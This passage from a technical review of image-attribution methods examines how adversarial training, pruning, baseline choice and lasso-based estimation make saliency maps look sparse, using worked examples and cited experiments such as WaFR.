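The adversarially trained ImageNet-100 network was also less accurate on unaltered images than the standard one (70.7% versus 87.3%), and the sum of its absolute gradients was about a fiftieth as large. The Gini index doesn't reflect the smaller sum because it doesn't depend on scale. If each network's total were divided equally among the share of pixels that its index implies, a bright pixel in the adversarially trained network would have only about an eighth of the gradient of a bright pixel in the standard one. Smaller logits could account for part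 of this difference, but a sharper map doesn't necessarily mean that the network responds more strongly to the pixels that stand out.

Adversarial training doesn't always raise the index either. When Suwal and colleagues tried it on traffic-sign classifiers, the index rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on a German dataset and fell by 0.03 to 0.05 on LISA, an American one. They attribute this to the low resolution of the images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the index rose on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are also tiny.

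### Concentration as a weakness

Chalasani and colleagues see sparse attributions as a benefit because they keep explanations short, but Duan and colleagues (2023), who named the effect the "inequality phenomenon", consider it a danger. According to Chen and colleagues, Duan's group found that adversarially trained networks fail more often than standard ones when someone adds noise to a few of the pixels with the highest attributions or covers them up.

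A linear model shows why this might happen. If independent noise of variance σ² is added to each of k pixels with weights wᵢ, the variance of the model's score is σ² Σ wᵢ². When the absolute weights sum to C, that variance is σ²C²/k if they are all equal and σ²C² if one pixel has all the weight. Concentrating the weights can therefore increase the variance by up to a factor of k.

To test this, Chen and colleagues reduced the concentration directly. Their method, input gradient distillation, runs adversarial training with an extra term that rewards the network for having gradients in the same direction as a standard network's. They then covered the areas around each network's brightest pixels with black, grey or white squares up to 41 pixels wide. The table gives error rates in percent, counting only images that all the networks classified correctly beforehand. CutOut is a training technique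 that blanks out random squares. The Gini indices are for the plain gradient:

| Training | Gini, pixels | Gini, blocks | Black | Grey | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.544 | 0.328 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.933 | 0.565 | 32.3 | 10.9 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial with CutOut | 0.924 | 0.558 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial with distillation | 0.694 | 0.532 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 24.2 |

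The most informative comparison is between the networks in the second and last rows, which have similar accuracy, resistance to adversarial attack and total gradient. The one with less concentrated attributions made fewer errors with every colour. Its regional index barely changed, so distillation mostly spread the attribution among neighbouring pixels within the same regions. The comparison also shows that a network can keep most of its robustness without such extreme concentration.

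Other results fit the theory less well. CutOut left the concentration almost unchanged but reduced errors under black squares by a third, and it hardly affected errors under white ones. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network had a higher Gini index than the standard one but made fewer errors, 40.5% against 56.2% under black squares. On ImageNet-100, noise on randomly chosen pixels also hurt the adversarially trained network more than the standard one, so the weakness extended beyond the bright pixels.

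Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other factors matter, including confidence. The standard network gave the correct class an average probability of 97%, against 77% for the adversarially trained one, so its score had further to fall before the prediction changed. With the milder noise of ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately corrupted photographs, the order reversed. At the middle strength of Gaussian noise, the standard network misclassified 66.3% of the images, the adversarially trained one 38.2% and the distilled one 23.6%. A high Gini index therefore predicts fragility poorly when the networks differ in other ways.

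### Pruning weights

Pruning removes some of a network's weights, usually the smallest, to save memory and computation. One might expect a pruned network to use fewer pixels.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found some support for this. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. They repeated this cycle until 70% of the weights were gone, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. The Gini index peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients.

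The most concentrated maps weren't the most faithful. Suwal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. By this test, integrated gradients did best at 50% to 70% pruning, well past the peak in concentration. The team also found that heavy pruning changed the visual patterns behind the network's "parachute" predictions, mixing the canopies with unrelated textures and making the background more prominent. This would be surprising if pruning left only the essential evidence.

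In their traffic-sign experiments, Suwal and colleagues removed between 10% and 20% of the weights after training. The index rose or fell by no more than 0.01, although the maps looked cleaner to them. On LISA, pruning before training lowered the index by about 0.05 when they removed individual weights and by more than 0.2 when they removed whole structures such as filters.

Pruned networks usually need more training to recover their accuracy, and this extra training can itself change the attribution maps. As a control, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, gave an unpruned vision transformer the same extra training. On most measures of neurons, internal features and attribution maps, the extra training alone had at least as large an effect as removing 70% of the weights. The ImageNette study has no such control. Since its gains appeared after only 10% or 20% of the weights were removed,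 the retraining may well have caused some of them.

Zhang tested whether pruned networks make decisions with fewer parts, but didn't measure the Gini index. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of internal units that reproduced the network's decisions about that class with every other unit fixed at its average value. These sets contained 15.0% of the units in the original network and 15.8% in networks with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. The test covered units rather than pixels, but the result is evidence against assuming that a network with sparse weights also depends on fewer parts.

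Zhang's work also casts doubt on the faithfulness test. When Zhang deleted pixels in the order given by an attribution map, pruned networks lost confidence faster, which normally indicates a better map. But they also did so when the order was random. The map's advantage over a random order fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 after 70% pruning and 0.01 after 90%. The pruned networks were more fragile, and fragility could also explain some of the faithfulness gains on ImageNette.

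### Why agreement between gradient methods is weak support

The five attribution methods produced the same result on ImageNet-100, but they aren't independent measurements because they all use gradients. Input × gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and GradShap average gradients, with GradShap doing so between the image and randomly chosen baselines. If the gradient is concentrated throughout the area that these methods sample, all five indices will be high. Sharing a baseline can make them agree even more.

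Chalasani and colleagues also used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, and got similar gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. DeepSHAP still passes contributions backwards through the network, much as a gradient calculation does. For their logistic regression models, its average Gini index was almost identical to that of integrated gradients.

Another problem is that adversarial training acts on the gradient itself. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer networks, the adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus the largest sum of absolute integrated gradients of the loss between the image and any altered copy within ε. So the training penalizes a quantity closely related to the one researchers later use to judge its effect.

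A network's gradient at a pixel can shrink while the network still relies on that pixel, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a function that rises and then stays flat. Adversarial training encourages this flatness around the training images. Integrated gradients can still detect the pixel's contribution, so the increase in their sparsity from 0.633 to 0.936 is better evidence of real concentration than the plain gradient's increase, though it comes from a single path.

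Methods that don't use gradients, such as occlusion or sampled Shapley values on patches, would provide more independent support, as would replacing the whole background at once. The closest test so far is the one with coloured squares, where covering the bright areas did more damage to the adversarially trained ImageNet-100 network than to the standard one. That test doesn't show whether the adversarially trained network could do without the rest of the image. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to the background, which is a reason to doubt that it could.

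## How the baseline decides which regions score near zero

Using the same baseline for two networks makes their maps easier to compare, but the baseline still influences which regions score near zero in each map. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, so a region that equals its baseline scores exactly zero, however strongly the model responds to it.

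Take a model that adds up the brightness of four regions with equal weight:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the image is (0, 0.2, 0.5, 1). The gradient is 1 everywhere, so each attribution is simply the region's difference from the baseline:

| Baseline | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Sum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.49 |
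| White | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.3 | 0.36 |
| Mid-grey | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.33 |

As the baseline changes, the zero attribution moves from the black region to the white one and then to the grey one, and region 2 changes from evidence for the class to evidence against it. The model's dependence on each region stays the same, since brightening any region by 0.1 always raises the score by 0.1. Every row also satisfies completeness. Occlusion and Shapley values would give the same numbers for this model, including the zeros.

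The effect can be much larger. Suppose the same kind of model is given an image with sixteen regions, fifteen black and one white. With a black baseline, the white region gets all the attribution and the Gini index is 0.94. With a white baseline, the fifteen black regions share the attribution equally and the index is 0.06. A handwritten digit on a black background is close to this case.

### A dark lesion on a black baseline

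Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from two benign kinds of skin lesion. Black is a common baseline for medical images, but they rejected it because melanomas are often dark. A dark lesion's pixels would be so close to the baseline that their attributions would be near zero, even if the diagnosis depended on them.

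Suppose a lesion has a brightness of 0.1, the healthy skin around it has a brightness of 0.8, and the average gradient is the same for both. With a black baseline, a skin pixel gets eight times as much attribution as a lesion pixel. With a white baseline, the lesion pixel gets 4.5 times as much as the skin pixel.

Margeloiu and colleagues say the lesion gets zero attribution under a black baseline, which is strictly true only for perfectly black pixels. They argue this from the formula, and the maps they show use noise baselines, but the formula is enough to establish the problem.

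A black baseline may also not be neutral here. If the network has learned that dark skin marks suggest melanoma, it might give a black image a high melanoma score. If the photograph had a logit of 5 and the black image a logit of 4, the attributions would sum to just 1, so the map would account for little of the evidence for melanoma.

The same problem affects ordinary photographs. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), maps with a zero baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects in the example images.

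### Plain sky and other small changes

Occlusion also gives zero attribution to a region that already matches its replacement, even though it doesn't multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Replacing the region leaves the image unchanged, so the model's score stays the same. The region's Shapley value is also zero, because adding the region never changes the score, whatever order the regions are added in.

A region can also score near zero because the baseline nearly matches it. Suppose the pixels in a patch of plain sky range from 0.70 to 0.72, and we replace them with their mean of 0.71. No pixel changes by more than 0.01, so the network's output will probably barely change, but this may only be because we removed so little. The patch is still smooth and blue, so a network that uses blue sky to recognise aeroplanes can still do so.

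Blurring removes much more information from a patch of fur or leaves than from a smooth region. A blurred baseline therefore tends to give textured regions higher scores, even if the network relies on both kinds of region. A blur can also leave a lot of information in the image, as it did for the coucal in the SEAMS experiments.

Covering the sky with a black square removes the blue, but it also adds a dark object with four sharp edges. If the score falls, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing the sky and how much from adding the square.

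### What each baseline counts as absence

Each common replacement has its own idea of what an absent region looks like, and its own blind spot:

| Replacement | What counts as absence | Regions likely to score near zero | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | Dark regions | Black can itself be evidence for a class |
| Mean colour | The dataset's average colour | Regions close to that colour | Flat patches look unnatural |
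| Blur or local mean | No fine detail | Smooth regions | Colours and rough shapes remain |
| Random noise | No visible structure | Mid-grey regions, after averaging over many draws | Noise looks unlike any photograph |
| Other real images | Whatever those images show in the same place | Regions typical of their position | Pasted pieces bring in evidence of their own |
| Generated infill | What a second model expects to be there | Regions predictable from their surroundings | The generator can redraw what the mask removed |

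Many programs subtract the dataset's mean colour from an image before passing it to the network. An input of all zeros then represents the mean colour, although people often call the zero baseline "black".

A uniform-noise baseline avoids favouring one fixed colour. Goh and colleagues compared it with a zero baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked squares of each image one at a time and measured the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. Using one random noise image instead of the zero baseline reduced the area from 23.63 to 21.51 for DenseNet121 and from 22.87 to 21.05 for ResNet152.

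The test may have favoured noise, however, because Goh and colleagues also filled the removed squares with uniform noise. A map made with a noise baseline should do well on a test that also uses noise. Averaging over five noise images barely changed the areas, though it made the maps smoother. They also point out that networks never see uniform noise in training, so it is as much of an outlier as a black image.

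Margeloiu and colleagues tried another kind of noise baseline, which adds Gaussian noise to the photograph itself. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then the noise with its sign reversed, so it doesn't depend on the region's content. In the four-region model, the signed attributions would average to zero everywhere, although every region matters. SmoothTaylor, which Goh and colleagues designed to avoid a fixed baseline, has the same property when it uses Gaussian noise. In a real network the average needn't be zero, because the gradient changes from one noisy copy to the next. But a nonzero average reflects how the gradient varies around the image, which differs from how much each region contributes.

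### Averaging over real images

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed using the training images themselves as baselines. Their method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over all of them:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is an average over training images x′ and over values of α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, the method repeatedly draws a random training image, picks a random point on the line between it and the image being explained, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two images. It then averages the results. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their maps of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The attributions sum to the image's score minus the average score of the training images.

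When the baseline is a set of training images, a black pixel can get a large attribution, because most of those images have something brighter in its place. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) showed this by using DeepSHAP on a CIFAR-10 network that was about 76% accurate. They compared a single black baseline with 1,000 random training images. The black baseline gave dark pixels very little attribution even when they made up much of the picture, while the training images gave them a large share. Integrated gradients and a sampling method for Shapley values showed the same bias against dark pixels.

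Chen, Lundberg and Lee consider the second set of maps more sensible, partly because the dark areas look important to a person. That is reasonable, but looking important to a person isn't independent evidence that the network relied on those areas. The experiment shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether dark pixels appear in the map.

Averaging over real images doesn't entirely remove the blind spot. In the four-region model, expected gradients gives the same result as using the average training image as the baseline. If the average brightness is 0.5 everywhere, region 3 still scores zero.

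Averaging the reference images into one baseline can give a different result from averaging the attributions for each reference if the model doesn't simply add up its inputs. Suppose a model squares the brightness of one region, which is 0.5 in the image and 0 and 1 in the two reference images. Averaging the references first gives a baseline of 0.5 and an attribution of zero. Comparing the image with each reference separately gives attributions of 0.25 and −0.75, which average to −0.25. Chen, Lundberg and Lee therefore recommend averaging the attributions rather than the baselines.

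Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on 18 measures of attribution quality, using synthetic data with correlated features. It beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by less than 5%. The data weren't images, so we can infer little from the results about how well the method handles dark objects or plain backgrounds.

### Filling the gap with a generated image

A generative model can fill a masked region with content that fits its surroundings, so the result may look like an ordinary photograph. This is close to what Sarpong and Commey call a conditional value function, which averages over the content that could plausibly appear given the parts still visible. Expected gradients doesn't require the replacement to fit the rest of the image. These two ways of treating a region as missing agree only if the regions are statistically independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph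 aren't.

Realistic infill can also give a score of zero to regions the model uses. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two regions that are always equally bright. If we mask one, a perfect generator can infer its brightness from the other and restore it exactly. The model's output doesn't change, so occlusion gives each region a score of zero.

Conditional Shapley values can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the model uses only the first region. Because the value of either region determines the value of the other, each gets half the credit. A region can therefore receive a high attribution because it predicts another region, even if it has no effect on the model's output.

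### When masked images confuse the network

A baseline may also make the masked image so unfamiliar that the network responds mainly to the mask. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

Researchers divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. In one example, a ResNet-50 stopped recognising a flatworm whether they blacked out the most important squares first, the least important first or a random selection. Its new predictions were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". With a random half of the squares blacked out, its predictions across the dataset shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the pattern of black squares served as evidence for those classes.

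Once Jain and colleagues had masked a quarter of the image, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. They report similar findings for other replacements, patch sizes and datasets. These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence for small sufficient subsets, because those searches specifically chose pixels that kept the prediction intact under a particular mask. But they suggest that such subsets may be sufficient partly because of how they combine with the mask.

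Missingness bias can also make a linear surrogate produce near-zero attributions. Suppose a network gives a class 90% probability on the full photograph but only about 1% on any copy with at least a quarter of its squares blacked out. LIME usually masks around half the squares at random, so almost every copy scores about 1%. A linear surrogate fitted to these nearly constant scores has small coefficients everywhere, even for regions the network uses on the intact photograph.

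To test how much the baseline colour matters, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, maps made with different colours agreed little more than random maps did.

They then covered the highest-ranked regions with black squares and checked how often the prediction changed. They tried rankings from the ResNet itself, a second ResNet trained from another random start, a vision transformer and a random number generator. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at roughly the same rate. The squares did such general damage that the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

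Vision transformers allow a different kind of removal. They convert each square patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and can run with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens for the masked patches. The small transformer they tested, ViT-S, usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

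The transformer's LIME maps were also perfectly consistent across baseline colours, but only because dropping tokens uses no colour. Better evidence for dropping tokens is that the transformer's own explanation beat the other three in the removal test. However, the method works only for whole patches, and the positions of the remaining tokens reveal the shape of the gap.

Jain and colleagues trained convolutional networks with half the patches blacked out at random. This greatly reduced the bias and let the removal test separate good explanations from random ones. But it also produces a new network, which may rely on more regions than the one we wanted to explain because it learned to find evidence in whatever patches remained.

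### Choosing and reporting a baseline

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) argues that a baseline should be neutral for the network, even if it doesn't look neutral to us. A neutral baseline in this sense lies on the decision boundary, where the network doesn't favor one class over another. The paper's method, Informed Baseline Search, looks for points on this boundary and chooses the most suitable one for each input.

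They give two reasons for avoiding a single fixed baseline such as black. First, if the baseline is far from the data, that distance can dominate the attributions, and inputs from different classes can get very similar maps. Second, they want the sign of an attribution to have a clear meaning. For example, if a larger hippocampus makes a network more likely to classify a brain as healthy, it should appear as a positive contribution to the healthy class. The four-region example shows that changing the baseline can easily reverse a sign.

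Even when the baseline must lie on the decision boundary, which regions get zero depends on the boundary point chosen. Suppose the four-region model predicts a class when its score is above 1. The baselines (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both score exactly 1, so both are on the boundary. The first gives attributions of (0, 0, 0, 0.7), and the second gives (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0).

Neutrality is also harder to define with 1,000 classes. An image halfway between two breeds of dog is neutral between those breeds but still clearly contains a dog. Morasso and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, so their results don't show whether their guidelines work for photographs.

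Sarpong and Commey take the view that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should therefore state them. Their 2026 survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. It grew out of five choices that can define an attribution:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
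- the distribution of altered inputs used to test the model
- the rule for passing contributions back through a network

A heatmap is hard to interpret without this information, and "we used integrated gradients" leaves out most of it. For a sparse map, the exact baseline is especially useful, including whether zero means black or the mean colour. Reporting it lets readers see which regions were likely to score near zero from the start, though the baseline may still be a poor choice.

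### Evaluation scores depend on the replacement too

A good score on a faithfulness test does not necessarily show that the baseline was suitable, because most of these tests also remove pixels and need something to replace them with. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

Schinagl and colleagues used two common tests. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the class probability as the image disappears, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so a higher score is better. The table gives results for ViT-B/16. AHA, their own method, trains a network to rank pixels. MDA, an existing method, searches for the best ranking separately for each image.

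| Method and test | Black | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, deletion | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.227 |
| Integrated gradients, insertion | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.614 |
| MDA, insertion | 0.577 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
| AHA, insertion | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.666 |

Changing the replacement from black to blur raised the deletion score of integrated gradients by 0.071. With black, the scores of all the methods except Grad-CAM differed by less than 0.05. A difference between two published scores computed with different replacements could therefore come more from the replacements than from the maps.

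The baseline can also change how the methods rank. On insertion, MDA scored slightly better than AHA with a black or mean-colour baseline, but AHA scored better with a blurred one. These differences are small, but papers often use differences of this size to claim that one method is better.

The standard test procedure for MDA uses a blurred image for insertion and a black one for deletion. Blur raises the insertion score and black lowers the deletion score, so both choices improve the result. For integrated gradients, the gap between the two scores is 0.351 with black for both tests, 0.387 with blur for both, and 0.458 with blur for insertion and black for deletion. Schinagl and colleagues average their main results over all three replacements, and list sensitivity to the replacement as a known weakness of these tests.

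### A different question or an artifact

A zero caused by the baseline can still be correct, because an attribution compares the input with that baseline, and different comparisons can have different correct answers.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a network that predicts from US health survey data whether someone will die within fifteen years. In its prediction for a 74-year-old man, age and sex had large attributions when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

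Both explanations are legitimate. A doctor might well want to know why this man's risk differs from that of similar patients, and his sex can't explain a difference between him and other men. The zero is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the network ignores sex.

For a doctor examining a skin photograph, healthy skin in the same place would probably be a much more useful baseline than a black rectangle. The skin around the lesion might then score near zero because it hardly differs from the baseline, which would be a reasonable answer to the doctor's question. If the lesion scored near zero only because it was almost as dark as a black baseline, that would be an artifact for anyone trying to find out what the diagnosis depended on.

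The choice of reference images also limits what we can conclude from a correct score near zero. Margeloiu and colleagues note that their dataset contains only one skin type. If we used its photographs as baselines, skin colour would probably get little attribution because healthy skin would look much the same in all of them. This would correctly show that skin colour explains little of the difference between these patients, but it wouldn't show how the network would respond to a patient with a different skin colour.

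## How the estimation method can push contributions to zero

Two people who explain the same network and image with the same baseline can still get zeros in different places, because most methods only estimate the contributions. Some estimators shrink small effects to zero. Others miss a region's contribution because of how they remove the region, or because they stop before reaching it.

### Penalties and small effects

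When a linear surrogate includes an ℓ1 penalty, we can work out exactly which regions end up at zero, at least in a simple case. Let zᵢ be +1 if a mask keeps region i and −1 if it hides it, and give all n masks equal weight. The lasso minimises

(1/2n) Σ (v(z) − φ₀ − Σ βᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose each mask hides about half the regions, and whether it hides one is uncorrelated with whether it hides another.

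1. Without a penalty, the best coefficient for region i is bᵢ, the average of zᵢ · v(z) over the masks.
2. Because zᵢ² is always 1 and the products of different regions average to zero, the objective splits into a constant plus a separate term for each region, ½(βᵢ − bᵢ)² + λ|βᵢ|.
3. For a positive βᵢ, the slope of this term is βᵢ − bᵢ + λ. It reaches zero at βᵢ = bᵢ − λ, which is positive only if bᵢ is larger than λ. Negative coefficients work the same way with the signs reversed.
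4. If bᵢ lies between −λ and λ, any move away from zero makes the objective worse, so the best coefficient is exactly zero.

The result is a rule called soft thresholding:

βᵢ = sign(bᵢ) · max(|bᵢ| − λ, 0)

The lasso moves every coefficient βᵢ towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. Restoring region i changes zᵢ from −1 to +1, which changes the predicted score by 2βᵢ. The lasso therefore sets the coefficient to zero for any region whose effect on the score is smaller than 2λ.

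In the earlier sixteen-region example, the effects were 6, 2, −1 and thirteen of 0.05. With a penalty of 0.1, they become 5.8, 1.8, −0.8 and thirteen zeros. The map no longer shows the background's total contribution of 0.65, and the Gini index rises from 0.81 to 0.89, although the model is the same.

The penalty affects spread-out evidence most. If we cut the region with an effect of 2 into sixteen equal pieces, each piece has an effect of 0.125, which is below the threshold of 0.2. The same penalty would then remove the second most important part of the image from the map.

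A penalty is still useful, however. Networks don't simply add up the effects of regions, and the part of the output that the linear fit misses behaves like noise. If that part has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of an effect estimated from 1,000 masks is about 0.13, more than twice the true background effect of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take 25,600 masks. A lasso may therefore set an effect to zero only because it was too small to detect with the masks available.

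Some surrogates also limit how many regions they keep. If an image has 196 patches and the fit keeps ten, at least 186 patches score exactly zero and the Gini index is at least 0.95, whatever the network does.

The packages SHAP, LIME and Captum let users change the regression or the number of regions it keeps. The defaults may differ between packages and versions, so anyone who finds many exact zeros should check the settings for the installed version. If there are many more masks than regions, it's also worth repeating the fit without the penalty or the limit.

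### When the lasso keeps one region of a pair

The lasso can also give zero to a region with a large effect if the masks usually hide it together with another region. Suppose every mask hides or shows two regions together, and restoring both raises the score by 4. With a penalty of 0.1, their coefficients must add up to 1.9, but the data don't determine how to divide that total. The pairs (1.9, 0), (0, 1.9) and (0.95, 0.95) fit equally well and have the same penalty.

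The software may return any of these splits, and which one it returns can depend on the order in which it updates the coefficients. A ridge penalty, which adds up squared coefficients, would favour the equal split, because 0.95² + 0.95² is half of 1.9².

Random masks rarely hide two regions in exactly the same pattern, but when there are only a few masks, the patterns can be nearly identical. Slight differences in the masks then determine which region keeps a nonzero contribution, and a new random seed may reverse the result.

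### A lasso map that needed a second map

In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) faced too many zeros when they designed WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine), a method that needs only a model's outputs. For a 224 × 224 image, WaFR scores 1,023 randomly masked copies. The image is divided into 256 patches, and each mask hides some of them by replacing each with its own average colour. The masks tend to hide neighbouring patches together, which makes the patches' effects harder to separate.

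WaFR fits a lasso with coefficients for single patches and for Haar wavelets, which are simple patterns that contrast one part of a square block with another, at several block sizes. A few wavelets can describe a broad area that would otherwise need a coefficient for every patch. To set the penalty for each image, WaFR tries 30 values and checks how well the model fitted with each one predicts the scores of masks left out of the fit.

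Many patches still tied, often at zero, so the map couldn't rank the whole image. Danese and colleagues therefore added a dense term. For each patch, it is the average class probability over masks that keep the patch minus the average over masks that hide it. The final map is

a = s / max|s| + 0.15 · d / max|d|

where s is the lasso map and d is the dense term after some smoothing. Because the formula divides each map by its own largest value, the dense term can never contribute more than 0.15. The background's brightness therefore depends partly on a number that the researchers tuned once on ResNet-50 and then used for every other model.

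They tested the parts of WaFR on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better):

| Version | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |
| Without the lasso | 0.117 | 0.725 | 0.097 | 0.672 |
| Without the dense term | 0.066 | 0.689 | 0.046 | 0.596 |

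The lasso helped find the patches whose removal did the most damage, but the maps did slightly better at insertion without it. Removing the dense term hardly affected deletion but clearly worsened insertion, so some patches that the lasso set to zero probably contained useful evidence. Smoothing and tie-breaking may also explain part of the dense term's benefit for insertion.

For larger images, WaFR uses only 127 masks for the same 256 patches, so an ordinary lasso on the patches would generally keep at most 127 of them and set at least 129 to zero, for any model. WaFR's wavelets loosen this limit because each one covers several patches. Even so, the lasso selected nothing for 1.2% of the image crops in VisA, a set of photographs of industrial defects, and those maps would have been blank without the dense term.

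Danese and colleagues also measured how much the maps changed with the random seed. For ResNet-50 with 127 masks and no wavelets, the average rank correlation between two maps of the same image was only 0.44. Adding the wavelets raised it to 0.53. Sampling noise probably causes much of this disagreement, so the lasso's choice between similar regions can't explain all of it. A patch that is dark in one map could easily be brighter in a map made with a different seed.

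### Redundancy and one-at-a-time removal

A method without a penalty can still miss redundant evidence. Suppose the target score is the larger of two region values, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. Removing both regions lowers the score to 0, but removing either one alone leaves it at 1, so occlusion gives both zero. Shapley values give each region 0.5.

If the second region's value is 0.9, the methods disagree in another way:

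| Method | Region with value 1 | Region with value 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first region because that region has the larger value all along the path from the baseline. Yet the second region alone could keep the score at 0.9.

Danese and colleagues found this pattern in an object detector for aerial photographs. They explained the detector's highest score for a class in each image, which depends only on the patch containing the highest-scoring detection. Integrated gradients therefore marked one object and left the others of the same class at zero. The map's brightest pixel lay on a correct object in 80% of the 20 images, but the map ranked object pixels above their surroundings no better than chance.

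Masking several regions at random makes redundancy easier to detect, but only up to a point. If any one of m identical regions is enough for the full score, and each mask hides them independently half the time, a region makes a difference only when all the others are hidden. Its average effect is

(½)^(m − 1)

This is 0.5 for two regions and 0.125 for four. With the penalty from the earlier example, the lasso would set all four coefficients to zero, so the map would be blank even though each region is sufficient evidence on its own.

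### Searching only where the score changes

Masking every small region of a very large image would take too long. For images larger than the network's normal input, WaFR therefore searches from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid, mask each square separately and record the change in score.
2. Select the squares whose change, in either direction, is more than 25% of the largest.
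3. Split the selected squares into quarters, mask each quarter and repeat until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide.
4. Fit the lasso and the dense term to 127 random masks of the whole image, and use them to rank everything the search left out.

In the sixteen-region example, the largest effect is 6, so the threshold is 1.5. The search would look more closely at only the regions with effects of 6 and 2. It would skip the region with an effect of −1 and the thirteen background regions.

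If the search follows one square at each level of an 8,192 × 8,192 image, it needs 49 runs of the model, plus 127 for the random masks, whereas masking every 8-pixel square separately would take more than a million runs.

WaFR's maps also look sparse because of how it combines the results. On ordinary images, only the small squares that the search picked out can have positive scores, and everything else gets a negative score. Danese and colleagues describe this as a design decision. They also tried keeping the lasso's positive and negative scores outside those squares. On VisA, this reduced the share of positive attribution inside the box around the defect only from 64.8% to 62.0%, but without the search the share was 18.7%. So most of the concentration on defects came from the search.

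The researchers tested WaFR's search on synthetic scenes in which a network had to detect a checkerboard among other textures. When each scene contained one checkerboard, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel lay on it at least 99.5% of the time, even in images 8,192 pixels wide. These scenes suited the method because they kept only those in which the checkerboard changed the logit by at least 1.

In scenes with several checkerboards, WaFR missed some when the model needed only one. It found one of two in one example and one of four in another. Removing a redundant copy barely changed the score, so WaFR never searched inside that copy's square. When the model averaged the evidence from up to sixteen checkerboards, WaFR found at least 95% of them.

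In further tests with two or four copies, WaFR, occlusion and two other removal methods each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can defeat any method that relies on such changes.

Because the threshold is relative, the search always refines the region with the largest change unless every change is exactly zero. In the example with values of 1 and 0.9, removing the first region lowers the score by 0.1, so the search would zoom in on that region and ignore the second. The bright spot would mark the largest single change, even though that change was small.

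### One tumour or several

Redundancy could matter a lot in medicine. Danese and colleagues applied WaFR to microscope slides of lymph nodes, some with more than five billion pixels. The classifier they explained combines evidence from many small tissue patches into one tumour score. In principle, one clear tumour could be enough for a high score, so the other tumours on the slide might have little effect on it.

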